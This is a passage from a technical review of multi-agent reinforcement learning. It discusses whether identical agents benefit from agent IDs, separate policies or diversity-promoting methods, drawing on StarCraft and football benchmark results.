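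This result shows that separate policies can work in StarCraft. It is weaker evidence that simultaneous updates caused the failures in Fu and colleagues' runs, because the critics also differed. Tessera and colleagues list HAPPO as having a shared critic, whereas each of Fu and colleagues' separate policies had its own. A shared critic learns from the whole team's experience, which would ease the shortage of data. Researchers would have to train separate policies with a shared critic and simultaneous updates on the same maps to distinguish the two causes.

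Fu and colleagues also ran HAPPO on a football simulator, with mixed results. In the "pass and shoot" scenario, it won 93.5% of episodes, compared with 53.3% for ordinary separate policies. In a hard counter-attack scenario, it won 29.2%, compared with 67.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. HAPPO's players also shared one reward, whereas the others had individual rewards.

The same football experiments suggest that the StarCraft ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Of six scenarios, separate policies beat the ID policy by 10 to 13 points in three, tied in two and lost by about 6 points in one. Individual rewards may explain part of this, because a network trained on one player's experience can learn more from a reward that reflects what that player did. In StarCraft, a unit's reward depends mostly on its teammates, so the unit's own contribution is harder for its network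 to detect.

### What an agent ID may contribute

A higher win rate with IDs may come from breaking ties between units rather than from each unit taking on a role. Suppose two Marines stand side by side with two enemies in range, and one Marine's fire is enough to finish either enemy. A policy without IDs gives the Marines nearly the same action probabilities, so they may waste shots on the same target. With IDs, the network can learn that the lower-numbered Marine should shoot the enemy on the left. A second later, when the situation has changed, both Marines may go back to behaving alike.

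An example of a lasting role would be Marine 3 always drawing the enemy's fire. Ties seem more likely to matter on 5m_vs_6m, where five units of the same type fight at a distance with similar views, but this is a guess based on the layout of the battle.

The ID can also indicate a unit's starting position, because each unit starts every battle on a given SMAC map in the same place. A network that receives the ID could therefore learn a separate opening move for each unit without using any other input.

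One could tell these uses apart by changing how the IDs are assigned during training. Reassigning them at random at the start of each battle would let a unit keep a role throughout the battle, but its ID would no longer indicate its starting position. With IDs reassigned at every step, units could still use them to break ties but not to maintain a lasting role. Fu and colleagues compared only fixed IDs with no IDs.

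All three uses are less demanding than the Specialisation game, where the ID has to determine an agent's whole behaviour. StarCraft units share most of the skills they need, such as approaching before shooting, concentrating fire and retreating when hurt. The ID has to change only some of their choices, and their different views of the battle already help them act differently. This may be why adding an ID works in StarCraft but fails in the much smaller Specialisation game.

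### Measured role difference and the benefit of separate policies

If separate policies pay off when units need to behave differently, the benefit should be larger on maps where trained units do behave differently. Hu and colleagues tested this with a measure they call role diversity. Comparing actions at a single moment would be misleading, because two footballers who pass the ball back and forth are always doing different things but have the same role. The measure therefore averages each agent's action probabilities over a stretch of time, from m steps before the current step T to m steps after it:

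rᵢ = (1 / (2m+1)) × Σₜ πᵢ,ₜ

The difference between two agents is then

d = KL(r₁ ‖ r₂) + KL(r₂ ‖ r₁)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Averaging over all pairs of agents gives the score for the team.

Hu and colleagues made these measurements on teams trained by value decomposition with separate networks. They then compared the rewards of separate and shared networks over eight training runs. The table shows their one-type maps, where the reward for a battle is normally at most about 20. The last column is the final reward with separate networks minus that with a shared network.

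| Map | Allied team | Role diversity | Gain from separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_4z | 3 Stalkers | 32.5 | +3.3 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 4 Marines | 19.3 | +4.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 18.7 | −0.8 |
| 2m | 2 Marines | 12.2 | −6.5 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 4 Marines | 12.1 | −0.2 |
| 4m_vs_5m | 4 Marines | 9.1 | −1.7 |

Separate networks did better only on the two maps with the highest role diversity. With QMIX as the learning method, separate networks again did better on 4m_vs_4z and worse on 3s_vs_5z and 4m_vs_5m. So some teams of identical StarCraft units gain from separate networks, even without a special method for updating them.

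Of the ten StarCraft maps in the study, 3s_vs_4z also had the highest role diversity, even though its team was three identical Stalkers and some other maps had teams of four different unit types. Identical units can therefore end up behaving less alike than units with different weapons.

Hu and colleagues conclude that designers should use separate policies when role diversity is large. This rule has some weaknesses. The role diversity scores for 4m_vs_4z and 3s_vs_5z are almost equal, yet separate networks gained 4.3 points on one and lost 0.8 on the other. A designer also has to train a team with separate networks before measuring its role diversity. Some of the measured difference between those networks may have arisen by chance during training without helping the team.

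The need for different behaviour can change during a battle. On 4m_vs_3z, role diversity was high while the Marines looked for good positions, fell when they fired at the same target, and rose again after the enemy broke up their formation. Hu and colleagues suggest that separate policies suit the first and last stages and a shared policy suits the middle one.

On 4m_vs_4z, a partly shared network did best, with a separate input layer for each Marine and one recurrent layer shared by all. Its reward rose by 14.7 from the point where the arrangements began to diverge, compared with 12.7 for separate networks and 8.4 for a fully shared one.

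The study also confirms that Christianos and colleagues' method, which groups similar agents before training, has trouble with identical ones. On 3s_vs_4z it put all three Stalkers in one group, so it did no better than full sharing. On 4m_vs_4z it split the four identical Marines into two pairs and recovered most of the benefit of separate networks, which suggests that even an arbitrary division of identical agents can help.

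### Fixed battles and the design of SMACv2

SMAC battles vary so little that a team can win some of them without observing enemies, teammates or health. *SMACv2* demonstrated this with "open-loop" policies, whose only inputs were the agent's ID and the current time step. It compared them with policies that received the usual observations plus the time step, using both QMIX and a multi-agent version of PPO.

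The open-loop policies did as well as the ordinary ones on the easy maps. They came close or won a substantial share of battles on some hard and very hard maps. Because the starting conditions are always the same, a team can succeed by learning one good sequence of actions and repeating it.

If the network in this experiment received only the time step, every unit would have the same action probabilities at every moment. Adding the ID lets one shared network store a separate script for each unit, such as "Marine 1 steps back at step 12 while Marine 2 keeps shooting". The experiment shows that fixed instructions attached to an ID can be enough to win on some maps. It does not show that the winning scripts differed between units, since a common sequence of targets might win an easy battle. Part of the ID's benefit in Fu and colleagues' table could come from such memorised instructions, which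 would be useless if the battle started differently.

SMACv2 makes scripts of this kind much less effective. It randomises the team's composition and starting positions in every episode, according to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Agent 1 may control a Marine at the front in one battle and a Medivac at the back in the next, so a rule such as "unit 1 is the decoy" picks a suitable unit only by luck.

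Randomisation undoes roles that depend on the ID alone, but agents can still use their IDs in other ways. For example, two Marines in the same battle can use their numbers to decide who shoots at which enemy. A network could also learn a conditional role, such as "among the Marines I can see, the one with the lowest number leads". This would be harder to learn than a fixed assignment because the network has to combine the ID with the observation, which caused the conflict in the Specialisation game.

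Recent work on SMACv2 still uses agent IDs. In *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026), observations include a one-hot agent ID, although the unit type behind each ID changes from one episode to the next. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* instead labels each unit by type. This lets a shared network treat Marines and Medivacs differently wherever they appear, but the label cannot distinguish two Marines.

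### Does StarCraft call for uniform behaviour?

Some researchers regard StarCraft as a task in which all agents should behave alike. *Prism* describes the best strategy in SMACv2 as "largely homogeneous", with agents concentrating their fire on the nearest enemy. Tessera and colleagues viewed SMAX, a set of StarCraft-like battles from the JaxMARL software library, in the same way and used it to check that their hypernetwork does not make agents behave differently when they should act alike.

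The comparison covered four kinds of battle, two in the style of SMAC and two in the style of SMACv2, with up to 20 agents. After 10 million training steps, the hypernetwork and the ordinary shared network had similar win rates in all four. The shared network sometimes learned slightly faster on the simpler maps.

Tessera and colleagues also varied the settings for the battle with 20 agents. The best hypernetwork won 44.6% of battles and the best shared network won 42.1%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The learning rate mattered far more than the choice of network. The shared network won 10.7% of battles at the lowest learning rate and 42.1% at the highest. Tuning the learning rate better for one arrangement than for another could therefore easily affect a StarCraft comparison more than sharing does.

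The hypernetwork performed better when its description of each agent had 4 numbers instead of 64. Tessera and colleagues suggest that short descriptions make it easier for agents to learn similar behaviour, which would suit a homogeneous task. But a shorter description also leaves the hypernetwork with fewer weights to train, which could improve performance regardless of how similarly the agents behave.

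The claim that SMAX needs homogeneous behaviour is mostly an assumption. Tessera and colleagues base it on earlier findings that shared networks do best in such battles, citing two papers, one of them by Fu and colleagues. In that paper, the best shared network used an ID and beat plain sharing by 54 points on 5m_vs_6m. Its success does not imply that agents should behave alike, because the ID lets them behave differently even with shared weights.

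The SMAX results do not show whether uniform behaviour is best. Both methods in the comparison shared weights, and if the shared network has an ID, as described in the paper's list of baselines, both could also produce different behaviour. The results are win rates, which do not measure how differently the agents acted. A team that loses more than half its battles has probably not found the best strategy, so even if its agents behaved uniformly, that would not show that uniform behaviour is best.

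The description in *Prism* is also incomplete. Concentrated fire is clearly useful, but teams following the hand-written "nearest enemy" rule won no battles on most of the hard SMAC maps, where trained teams can win nearly all their battles. The trained teams must have learned more than concentrated fire, and some of what they learned may require units to act differently at the same moment.

A direct test would train the same shared network on SMACv2 with and without an agent ID, then measure the win rate and how differently units of the same type behave. *HiComm* keeps the ID and studies communication, while *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* removes type labels instead. Until someone runs this comparison, the large benefit of an ID on 5m_vs_6m has been shown only for battles that always start the same way.

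## Training methods that encourage difference, and their ablations

An agent ID or a separate network allows agents to behave differently but does not encourage them to. Several training methods add that encouragement. If identical agents win more often after a method has made them behave less alike, their team probably lacked some useful difference. The improvement may have another cause, though, because most of these methods also change how agents explore or how many weights they have.

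### A bonus for recognisable behaviour

Li and colleagues used CDS to train the decoy team on corridor. The method gives the team extra reward when an agent can be identified from its behaviour, and it gives each agent its own small part of the network.

The bonus comes from the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ, the sequence of what it observed and did:

I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id)

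The entropy H(τ) measures how varied the whole team's trajectories are, and H(τ | id) measures how varied they remain once we know which agent produced them. Suppose two agents can each go left or right. If both toss a coin, both entropies are log 2, so the mutual information is 0. If both always go left, both entropies are 0, and so is the mutual information. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, H(τ) is log 2 and H(τ | id) is 0, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of log 2. The bonus therefore favours consistent differences over random behaviour, whether or not those differences are useful.

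A trajectory is a chain of observations and actions, so the mutual information splits into three parts:

I(τ; id) = E[ log p(o₀|id)/p(o₀) + Σₜ log p(aₜ|τₜ, id)/p(aₜ|τₜ) + Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ, aₜ, id)/p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ, aₜ) ]

The environment determines the first part, so it isn't used in training. The second part, the action term, is large when an agent's identity helps predict its next action. The third part, the observation term, is large when the agent's identity helps predict its next observation, for example because each agent goes to a different area.

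Li and colleagues compute the action term by turning each agent's action values into probabilities and comparing them with the average over all agents. For the observation term, they train two networks to predict the next observation, one with the agent's identity and one without it. The bonus is higher when the identity improves the prediction.

Comparing each agent with the team average is an approximation that matters in StarCraft. Units start every battle in the same places, so a unit's first observation may already reveal which unit it is. The exact mutual information would then be at its maximum from the start, and the exact action term would be zero because the history already identifies the agent. With the team average, the action term stays positive as long as the agents would act differently given the same history. Li and colleagues also tried a network that estimates the agent's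 identity from its history, but on 6h_vs_8z the team average performed slightly better and varied less between runs.

Training maximises the game reward plus β times the bonus. With β = 0.1, ten points of bonus count as much as one point of game reward, so a team could give up some game reward to make its agents more distinct.

### Shared values with individual corrections

The bonus has little effect if the network cannot produce different behaviour. CDS therefore adds two values for each action:

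Qᵢ(a | τᵢ) = Qˢ(a | τᵢ) + Qᵢᴵ(a | τᵢ)

All agents share Qˢ, while each agent i has its own Qᵢᴵ. The layers that process the history are also shared, so only the last layer is specific to each agent. CDS combines the agents' values with QPLEX and does not include an agent ID in the network's input.

An L1 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute individual values, keeps these corrections small. Penalties of this kind tend to push small numbers all the way to zero. In a simplified case, suppose the right correction for an action is d and training chooses x to minimise (x − d)² + λ|x|. The best x is zero if d is between −λ/2 and λ/2. Otherwise it is d moved towards zero by λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the setting for StarCraft, this would reduce corrections of up to 0.05 to zero and shrink larger ones by 0.05. Agents then rely on the shared values unless an individual correction reduces the error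 by more than it adds to the penalty.

A small game called Pac-Men shows the different roles of the two kinds of value. Four agents start in a central room, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. Paths of length 4, 8, 8 and 12 lead to four outer rooms, each with three dots to eat. New dots appear only when every room is empty, so the team benefits from sending one agent to each room. The team earns one point for each dot and loses 0.1 points at every step in which no agent eats.

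Agents trained with CDS spread out over the four rooms and outperformed teams trained with existing methods. Li and colleagues then measured how much the individual and shared values varied across actions. The individual values had more influence in the central room and on the paths, and the shared values had more in the outer rooms. The agents had learned to go to different rooms but to collect dots in the same way.

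### Results on six StarCraft maps

Li and colleagues compared CDS with QMIX, QPLEX and two other methods that encourage varied behaviour, MAVEN and EOI. They trained each method five times on each map. The last column shows the bonus weight they chose for each map.

| Map | Allied team | CDS compared with the other methods | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 6 Zealots | Better | 0.10 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | Better | 0.10 |
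| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | Better | 0.07 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | Better | 0.03 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | Similar | 0.04 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | Similar | 0.01 |

CDS did better on all four super hard maps, but only two of them, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, have a single type of allied unit. On the other two, the gains could come from telling unit types apart, as with agent IDs.

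Li and colleagues suggest that the two maps without a gain may require "pure homogeneity". That is hard to reconcile with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose shared policy's win rate on 5m_vs_6m rose by 54 percentage points when it was given an agent ID. The likely explanation is that the methods compared with CDS already had IDs, so the comparison tests whether agents gain from more difference than an ID provides. The Marines on 5m_vs_6m may need some difference, but no more than an ID provides.

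The bonus weight on that map was also only a tenth of the weight on the corridor map, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of strongly encouraging difference. Li and colleagues tuned the weight for each map, so a larger weight presumably did not help.

### What happens when parts of CDS are missing

Li and colleagues removed parts of CDS one at a time on corridor and in a hard counter-attack scenario from Google Research Football, a football simulator.

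| Version | Corridor | Football |
|---|---|---|
| No action term | Smallest loss | Smallest loss among changes to the bonus |
| No observation term | Larger loss | Larger loss |
| No bonus at all | Larger loss | Larger loss |
| Bonus for varied trajectories, regardless of identity | About as good as QPLEX | Larger loss |
| No L1 penalty | About as good as QPLEX | About as good as MAVEN |
| Fully shared network with agent ID | Acceptable | Worse than QPLEX |

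The version that ignores identity is the best test of whether exploration alone explains the gain. It rewards the team only for H(τ), so agents benefit from trying many things but not from differing consistently from one another. On corridor it did worse than training with no bonus, so general encouragement to explore does not account for the gain on that map. The Zealots benefited from a bonus that depended on which agent was acting, at least while they were learning.

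Removing the L1 penalty let agents develop individual values freely, but most of the benefit on the corridor map disappeared, so more freedom to differ is not always better. The penalty may help by making agents learn common skills from everyone's experience, which would fit the poor results of separate policies on many StarCraft maps.

The fully shared version kept the bonus but replaced the individual layers with an agent ID. On the corridor map, one network with an ID could apparently learn much of the difference in behavior that the bonus encouraged. In football, the fully shared version did worse than QPLEX, which had an ID but no bonus. Li and colleagues conclude that football requires more individual network capacity than StarCraft.

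### Football without a diversity bonus

The strongest evidence against the need for a diversity bonus also comes from football. Fu and colleagues compared two versions of CDS with policy gradient methods without the bonus. The table gives median win rates in percent over six runs.

| Scenario | Shared policy with agent ID | Separate policies | CDS with QMIX | CDS with QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
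| Three against one | 90.7 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 75.1 |

Separate policies beat both versions of CDS in five of the six scenarios, and the shared policy with an ID did so in four. Some margins were small, as in the corner scenario, where separate policies led the better version of CDS by less than one point. In the two counter-attack scenarios, however, both policy gradient methods won nearly twice as often as CDS, or more.

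In the hard counter-attack scenario, where the fully shared version of CDS had failed, a shared policy with an ID did as well as separate policies. The earlier failure therefore depended on the learning method, the reward or both, and was not a general limit of shared networks with IDs.

CDS won clearly only in "pass and shoot", which has two learning players. Fu and colleagues think that the distance-based rewards led the policy gradient agents into a poor strategy and that better exploration might have helped them escape it. But HAPPO, which has no diversity bonus, beat CDS in both "pass and shoot" and "run, pass and shoot", winning 98.7% of episodes in the latter. HAPPO used a different reward, so the comparison is inexact, but its results show that agents could succeed without a diversity bonus.

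The table is not an entirely fair test of CDS, because Fu and colleagues kept its original settings but used different rewards. In Li and colleagues' football experiments, the team received 100 points for winning and −1 otherwise, only at the end. Fu and colleagues gave players frequent rewards for scoring and for progress towards the goal. A bonus weight that suits one set of rewards may be much too large or small for another.

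More importantly, the players in the first two columns could also behave differently, because they had IDs or separate weights. Their success is evidence only that football teams can do well without a bonus for difference. A plain shared policy would have been the natural test of whether they can do well without difference, but the table has no column for one. It also omits QMIX and QPLEX without the bonus, so we cannot tell how much the bonus helped CDS.

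### Sharing experience or parts of a network

Other methods try to keep the benefits of sharing without adding a reward bonus for different behaviour. Agents in SEAC (shared experience actor-critic) share data instead of weights. Li and colleagues describe them as sharing their trajectories for training.

When agent i learns from an action taken by agent k, it has to account for how likely it would have been to take that action itself. The standard correction multiplies the update by πᵢ(a | o) / πₖ(a | o). If a decoy runs away with probability 0.5 and a fighter would do so with probability 0.01, the fighter weights that experience by 0.02. Agents therefore learn a lot from each other while they behave alike and less as they specialise. This would ease the shortage of data that holds back separate policies, while still letting each agent develop its own behaviour.

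A different approach gives all agents the same weights but switches some of them off for each agent. In *Kaleidoscope* (2024), Li, Pan and Zhang write the weights of agent i as

θᵢ = θ₀ ⊙ Mᵢ

Each agent i multiplies the shared weights θ₀ entry by entry (⊙) by its own mask Mᵢ, a list of zeros and ones. The agent learns a threshold for every weight, and the mask keeps a weight only if the weight's absolute value exceeds its threshold. With shared weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2, for example, one agent might keep the first two and another the first and last, so they would still train the first weight together.

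Another training term rewards differences between masks. Weights that every agent has switched off occasionally restart from new values, so the network does not gradually lose capacity.

In World, a game where four predators chase prey, the masked agents split into two pairs and surrounded their targets, while agents with a plain shared policy all pursued the same prey. The term that rewards different masks mattered most to the method's performance. Without it, masking made the team worse because each agent had fewer usable weights. Fixed masks also did worse than masks the agents could adjust during training.

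Kaleidoscope also beat the alternatives on SMACv2, but there it used one mask per unit type. All Marines shared a mask, so the result is not evidence that identical units gain from different weights. The World task is more relevant because each predator had its own mask. But the training term measures differences between masks, which do not always lead to different behaviour.

*Prism* applies masks to a more compact description of the network. It writes a matrix of weights as

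W = U · diag(s) · Vᵀ

All agents share the patterns in U and V, and the numbers in s determine how strongly the network uses each pattern. About half of these strengths are the same for the whole team, and each agent scales the rest separately. Masking the strengths requires far less memory than masking every weight. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs and a team of 27 Marines, the paper's formulas give 9,984 stored numbers, compared with 114,688 for masks on individual weights.

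Network size can affect performance, so *Prism* includes comparisons in which all methods have about the same number of weights. In one SMACv2 scenario, separate networks had 196,535 weights in total and the Prism network had 194,997. A second comparison used half as many weights. Prism remained competitive in both, which makes it less likely that its results come from extra capacity.

An ablation on a simulated four-legged robot, with each agent controlling one part of the body, separates the effect of the new description of the weights from the effect of differences between agents. A shared network with agent IDs improved when it adopted the new description, and improved again when agents received their own masks and an incentive to make them differ. Comparing only the first and last versions would make both gains look like effects of difference. However, the robot's agents control different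 parts, and on SMACv2, Prism gives units of the same type the same mask, so neither test isolates the effect of difference on identical units.

### Setting the amount of difference directly

A bonus makes difference part of what the team is trying to achieve. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and fix how different the agents must be. Their method, DiCo, gives every agent a common policy plus an individual deviation:

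πᵢ(o) = π_h(o) + (D_target / D_current) · π_h,ᵢ(o)

π_h is the shared part and π_h,ᵢ is agent i's deviation. D_current is the average distance between the agents' deviations over the observations seen in training, and D_target is the distance the researcher wants. If two robots' deviations are +0.2 and −0.2, the distance is 0.4. With a target of 1.2, DiCo multiplies both deviations by 3, giving +0.6 and −0.6.

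The target applies to the average over all observations, so agents can act alike in some situations and very differently in others. In a task where two robots had to reach different goals, they learned to differ most when they were between the goals and had to move in opposite directions, and to behave more alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

A game of tag gives the clearest evidence that a team's policies can differ too little. Two chasers shared a reward for touching an escaping agent. When the difference between their policies was fixed at zero, both ran straight at the escaping agent. When the difference was left unconstrained, it measured about 0.3, and the chasers behaved much the same and scored only slightly better. Fixing it at 0.3 gave the same reward as leaving it unconstrained. Fixing it at 0.6 nearly doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to close in from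 two sides, mark the escaping agent and cut off its path.

The networks at 0.3 and 0.6 had the same structure and number of weights and trained on the same reward, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain. The agents without a set level could also have learned the better strategy, but did not. Giving each agent its own weights therefore does not guarantee that the agents will discover a useful division of labour.

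The same method can also make a team worse. When both robots had to reach the same goal, their reward fell as the target level of difference rose, and at the highest level only one of them arrived. When the robots had different goals, some difference helped, but too high a target made training unstable. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how much difference a task requires, or try several levels.

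These experiments do not show whether an agent ID would have been enough, because the chasers with a target of zero shared a policy without one. DiCo also requires continuous actions, such as the force on a robot, so it does not directly apply to StarCraft's separate commands to move or attack.

### Letting roles and groups change

Most of the methods described so far attach a difference to a particular agent. ROMA and RODE instead learn roles and choose them based on what each agent has observed and done, so an agent can change roles when its situation changes. ROMA adds a training term that encourages specialised roles. RODE gives each role a subset of the actions, so one role might consist mainly of moving and another of attacking.

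In Fu and colleagues' StarCraft comparison, their shared policy with an ID won more often than RODE on all five maps with one unit type, by margins from 2 percentage points on 10m_vs_11m to 34 on corridor. On 5m_vs_6m, RODE won 71% of battles, twice as many as the plain shared policy but 18 points fewer than the policy with an ID. Learned roles may have helped RODE beat the plain shared policy there, but RODE also uses value decomposition while the other methods use policy gradients, and that difference may have contributed too.

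HetDPS, the method in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly changes which agents share a network. It measures the distance between agents i and j as

dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[ Fᵢ(·|x) ‖ Fⱼ(·|x) ] p(x) dx

F describes a property of an agent, such as how its state changes after an action. D compares the two agents' results in situation x, and p(x) gives more weight to situations that are common in training. HetDPS learns these descriptions from the agents' experience, groups similar agents and trains one network per group. It later remeasures the distances and regroups the agents, matching new groups to old ones so that agents can inherit trained policies.

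HetDPS addresses a weakness of Christianos and colleagues' method, which forms its groups once, before identical agents have had a chance to specialise. It matched or beat the other sharing methods on the tasks in its paper, but trained at only 71% of the speed of a plain shared network.

Two of its StarCraft maps, MMM and MMM2, have the same mix of allied units. The agents tended towards uniform policies on the easier MMM, but on MMM2 the measured distances between their policies closely followed the unit types. So how much a team's policies differ depends on the battle as well as on its units.

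The paper also reports that teams with only one unit type came to divide roles, and it treats the advantage over plain sharing as evidence of how much this division helps. That reading is too strong, because groups with separate networks come to behave differently whether or not the difference helps, and regular regrouping may itself help agents escape a poor strategy.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* goes further and separates behaviour from identity. Its agents share a policy, and a second network adjusts the last layer for each agent when an event occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate disappearing. The adjusted output is

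z = Wφ(o) + αDCφ(o)

The shared network turns the observation into features φ(o), and W is its usual last layer. The small matrices C and D depend on the event and the agents' observations. Both matrices stay fixed between events, which avoids the instability of generating new weights at every step.

The decoy tactic on the corridor map shows why it could help to assign roles by the current situation rather than by fixed agent IDs. When the first decoy dies, another Zealot has to take over. A policy with fixed IDs could learn that Zealot 4 replaces Zealot 2, but that rule fails if Zealot 4 is already dead or too far away. A policy that responds to the death could choose a replacement from the Zealots that are still alive and close enough.

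The number α sets the amount of difference, much as in DiCo, but the measure compares the behaviours in use across many parallel games instead of comparing fixed agents. This matters when a whole team changes behaviour at once. If two agents both search at first and both carry later, comparing them at any moment shows no difference, even though the team has used two behaviours.

The method outperformed established alternatives and was the only one in the study to solve tasks in which agents had to exchange behaviours in sequence. It also worked in situations absent from training. The paper proves that training ignores any part of the reward gradient that would change the set level of difference, and concludes that diversity does not interfere with maximising reward. This conclusion holds only for teams at the chosen level. If the best team is more uniform than the target allows, the constraint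 still reduces reward, as it did when DiCo's robots had to reach the same goal.

### Exploration, extra weights and tuning

Even a clear gain from one of these methods can have several explanations. Agents that differ try a wider range of joint plans, which may help them find a good strategy, even one that does not require them to differ much. For instance, S2Q's better exploration helped on 6h_vs_8z, although S2Q does not reward agents for differing.

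Li and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. They calculated the observation term in two ways, by predicting an agent's next observation and by guessing the agent's identity from that observation. Both estimate the same mutual information, but predicting observations worked noticeably better on 6h_vs_8z. They suspect that this method also acts like curiosity, rewarding agents for reaching situations that the networks cannot yet predict. If so, some of CDS's gain on that map came from exploration rather than from differences between agents.

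Extra capacity is a less likely explanation for the gain from CDS. On 6h_vs_8z, each Hydralisk's individual layer has about 900 weights, compared with more than 12,000 in the shared recurrent layer, and these additional weights brought little benefit without the L1 penalty. Other improvements matter more in Kaleidoscope, which also changes the critic on the continuous-control tasks. In an ablation on the four-legged robot, this change contributed to the gain from early in training.

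Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation for CDS's advantage. Li and colleagues considered three values for each of three bonus settings, or 27 combinations, and tuned them on 6h_vs_8z and corridor, the two one-type maps where CDS did better. They then adjusted β for the other maps. The competing methods ran with their original settings, which their developers had already tuned, but not necessarily for these six maps. Such settings can matter a great deal, as the learning rate did in Tessera and colleagues' SMAX battles.

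To separate the effect of exploration during training from the effect of differences during play, one could take a trained CDS team and replace every agent's individual values with their average, without further training. The agents would keep what they had learned in common but lose their individual preferences. If the team still won as often, the differences had mainly helped it learn. If its win rate fell sharply, the team probably relied on them during the battle.

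## What trained teams of identical agents do

Two teams can win equally often while dividing the work differently, or not dividing it at all. To find out what the agents do, researchers watch recorded battles, compare the agents' policies on the same observations, or read the policy itself when it is a short program.

### Three tactics seen in recorded battles

The decoy on the corridor map comes from a team that Li and colleagues trained with CDS. This method gives each Zealot its own small value layer and rewards behaviour that reveals which agent is acting. In the battle they illustrate, one Zealot lures enemies away from the group, and then another does the same.

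Luring is a role here because it lasts for many steps and helps only if the teammates do something else, but the role passes from one Zealot to another. If the same Zealot lures first in every battle, its individual layer is probably the cause. If the first to lure is always the Zealot closest to the enemy, the cause is the difference in observations, and a plain shared policy could produce the same behavior. One illustrated battle is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

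On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot, which has to reach a Marine to hurt it. Fu and colleagues found a team whose Marines stand still and take turns firing. By default, the Zealot moves towards whichever Marine is attacking it, so it keeps turning back and forth between them and dies without reaching either. Marines that choose their actions independently win by moving around to keep a safe distance instead.

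Fu and colleagues trained the turn-taking Marines with an autoregressive policy, in which each agent sees the actions earlier agents have just chosen. Both Marines ran the same network, without an ID. They chose in a random order at every training step, so neither could learn to be the one that always chooses first.

Marines could use this tactic without seeing each other's choices. Once two Marines with memory happened to fire on different steps, each could keep firing on every second step, just as agents with memory can settle into different actions in a repeated XOR game. Independent training didn't find this solution. The autoregressive policy also had a different network structure and a five times larger bonus for random exploration, so its access to teammates' actions may not be the only reason it found the tactic.

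The same kind of policy produced the third tactic. On 3s_vs_5z, the three Stalkers move towards different corners, so that each faces only one or two of the five Zealots. Fu and colleagues plotted where the units spent their time, which is better evidence than a single battle, and found that Stalkers with independent policies never spread out. Spreading out isn't necessary to win on this map, though. The autoregressive team won 100% of its battles, but so did the team using a shared policy with an agent ID, and the team with separate policies won 94%.

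In their football experiments too, the team that looked more coordinated scored only slightly more often. In the "three against one" scenario, players with an autoregressive policy passed the ball among all three before scoring, while independent players took long shots. The passing team scored in 92.7% of episodes, compared with 90.7% for a shared policy with an ID.

### Marines that fall back when hurt

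Guo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration*, gave a shared network one layer whose weights differ from unit to unit and change during the battle. At each step, their method, SHPPO, does the following for every unit:

1. A shared encoder turns the unit's observation and memory into a normal distribution over three numbers.
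2. The method draws three numbers from that distribution. These are the unit's latent variables, a compact description of its current strategy.
3. A shared decoder turns the latent variables into the weights of one layer in the unit's policy network.

The encoder receives no agent ID, so two Marines with the same observation and memory have the same distribution over latent variables and the same overall chance of taking each action. SHPPO is therefore still a shared policy, although its changing layer makes it more flexible.

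Guo and colleagues plotted the agents' latent variables during a battle on MMM2, where seven Marines fight alongside two Marauders and a Medivac. At step 11, three Marines with low health had fallen back while the other Marines kept attacking, and the two groups' latent variables formed separate clusters. Near the end, when the enemy was almost beaten, the Marines attacked regardless of their health.

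The seven Marines are identical but do different things at the same moment. A single rule that depends on health and the state of the battle would be enough to explain this. The clusters are also partly a product of the training, because one term in the training objective rewards agents for having latent variables that point in different directions. Some separation would probably appear even if it did not help the team.

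For teams of one unit type, the evidence is win rates. On 8m_vs_9m, where eight Marines fight nine, SHPPO won 85.5% of battles, while the methods it was compared with won 65.2% to 81.0%. Guo and colleagues then replaced the encoder's input with zeros, so that every Marine had the same distribution over latent variables at every step. The win rate fell considerably, and by more than it did on MMM2. This is stronger evidence that the changing layer helps than the clusters are. But the zeros both removed the differences between Marines and stopped each Marine from adjusting its layer during the battle, and either could have caused the drop.

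### Measuring difference at the same observation

A measure of difference allows researchers to compare teams without relying on selected battles. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare what two agents would do if they received the same observation. For agents i and j, the distance is

d(i, j) = average over observations o of W₂( πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o) )

and the System Neural Diversity (SND) of the team is the mean of d(i, j) over all pairs of agents. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is the difference between their means.

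Suppose three robots each choose a forward speed. At one observation, their average speeds are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with the same spread, so the three pairwise distances are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.4. At a second observation, all three choose 0.5, so every distance is 0. If these are the only two observations, the team's SND is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2.

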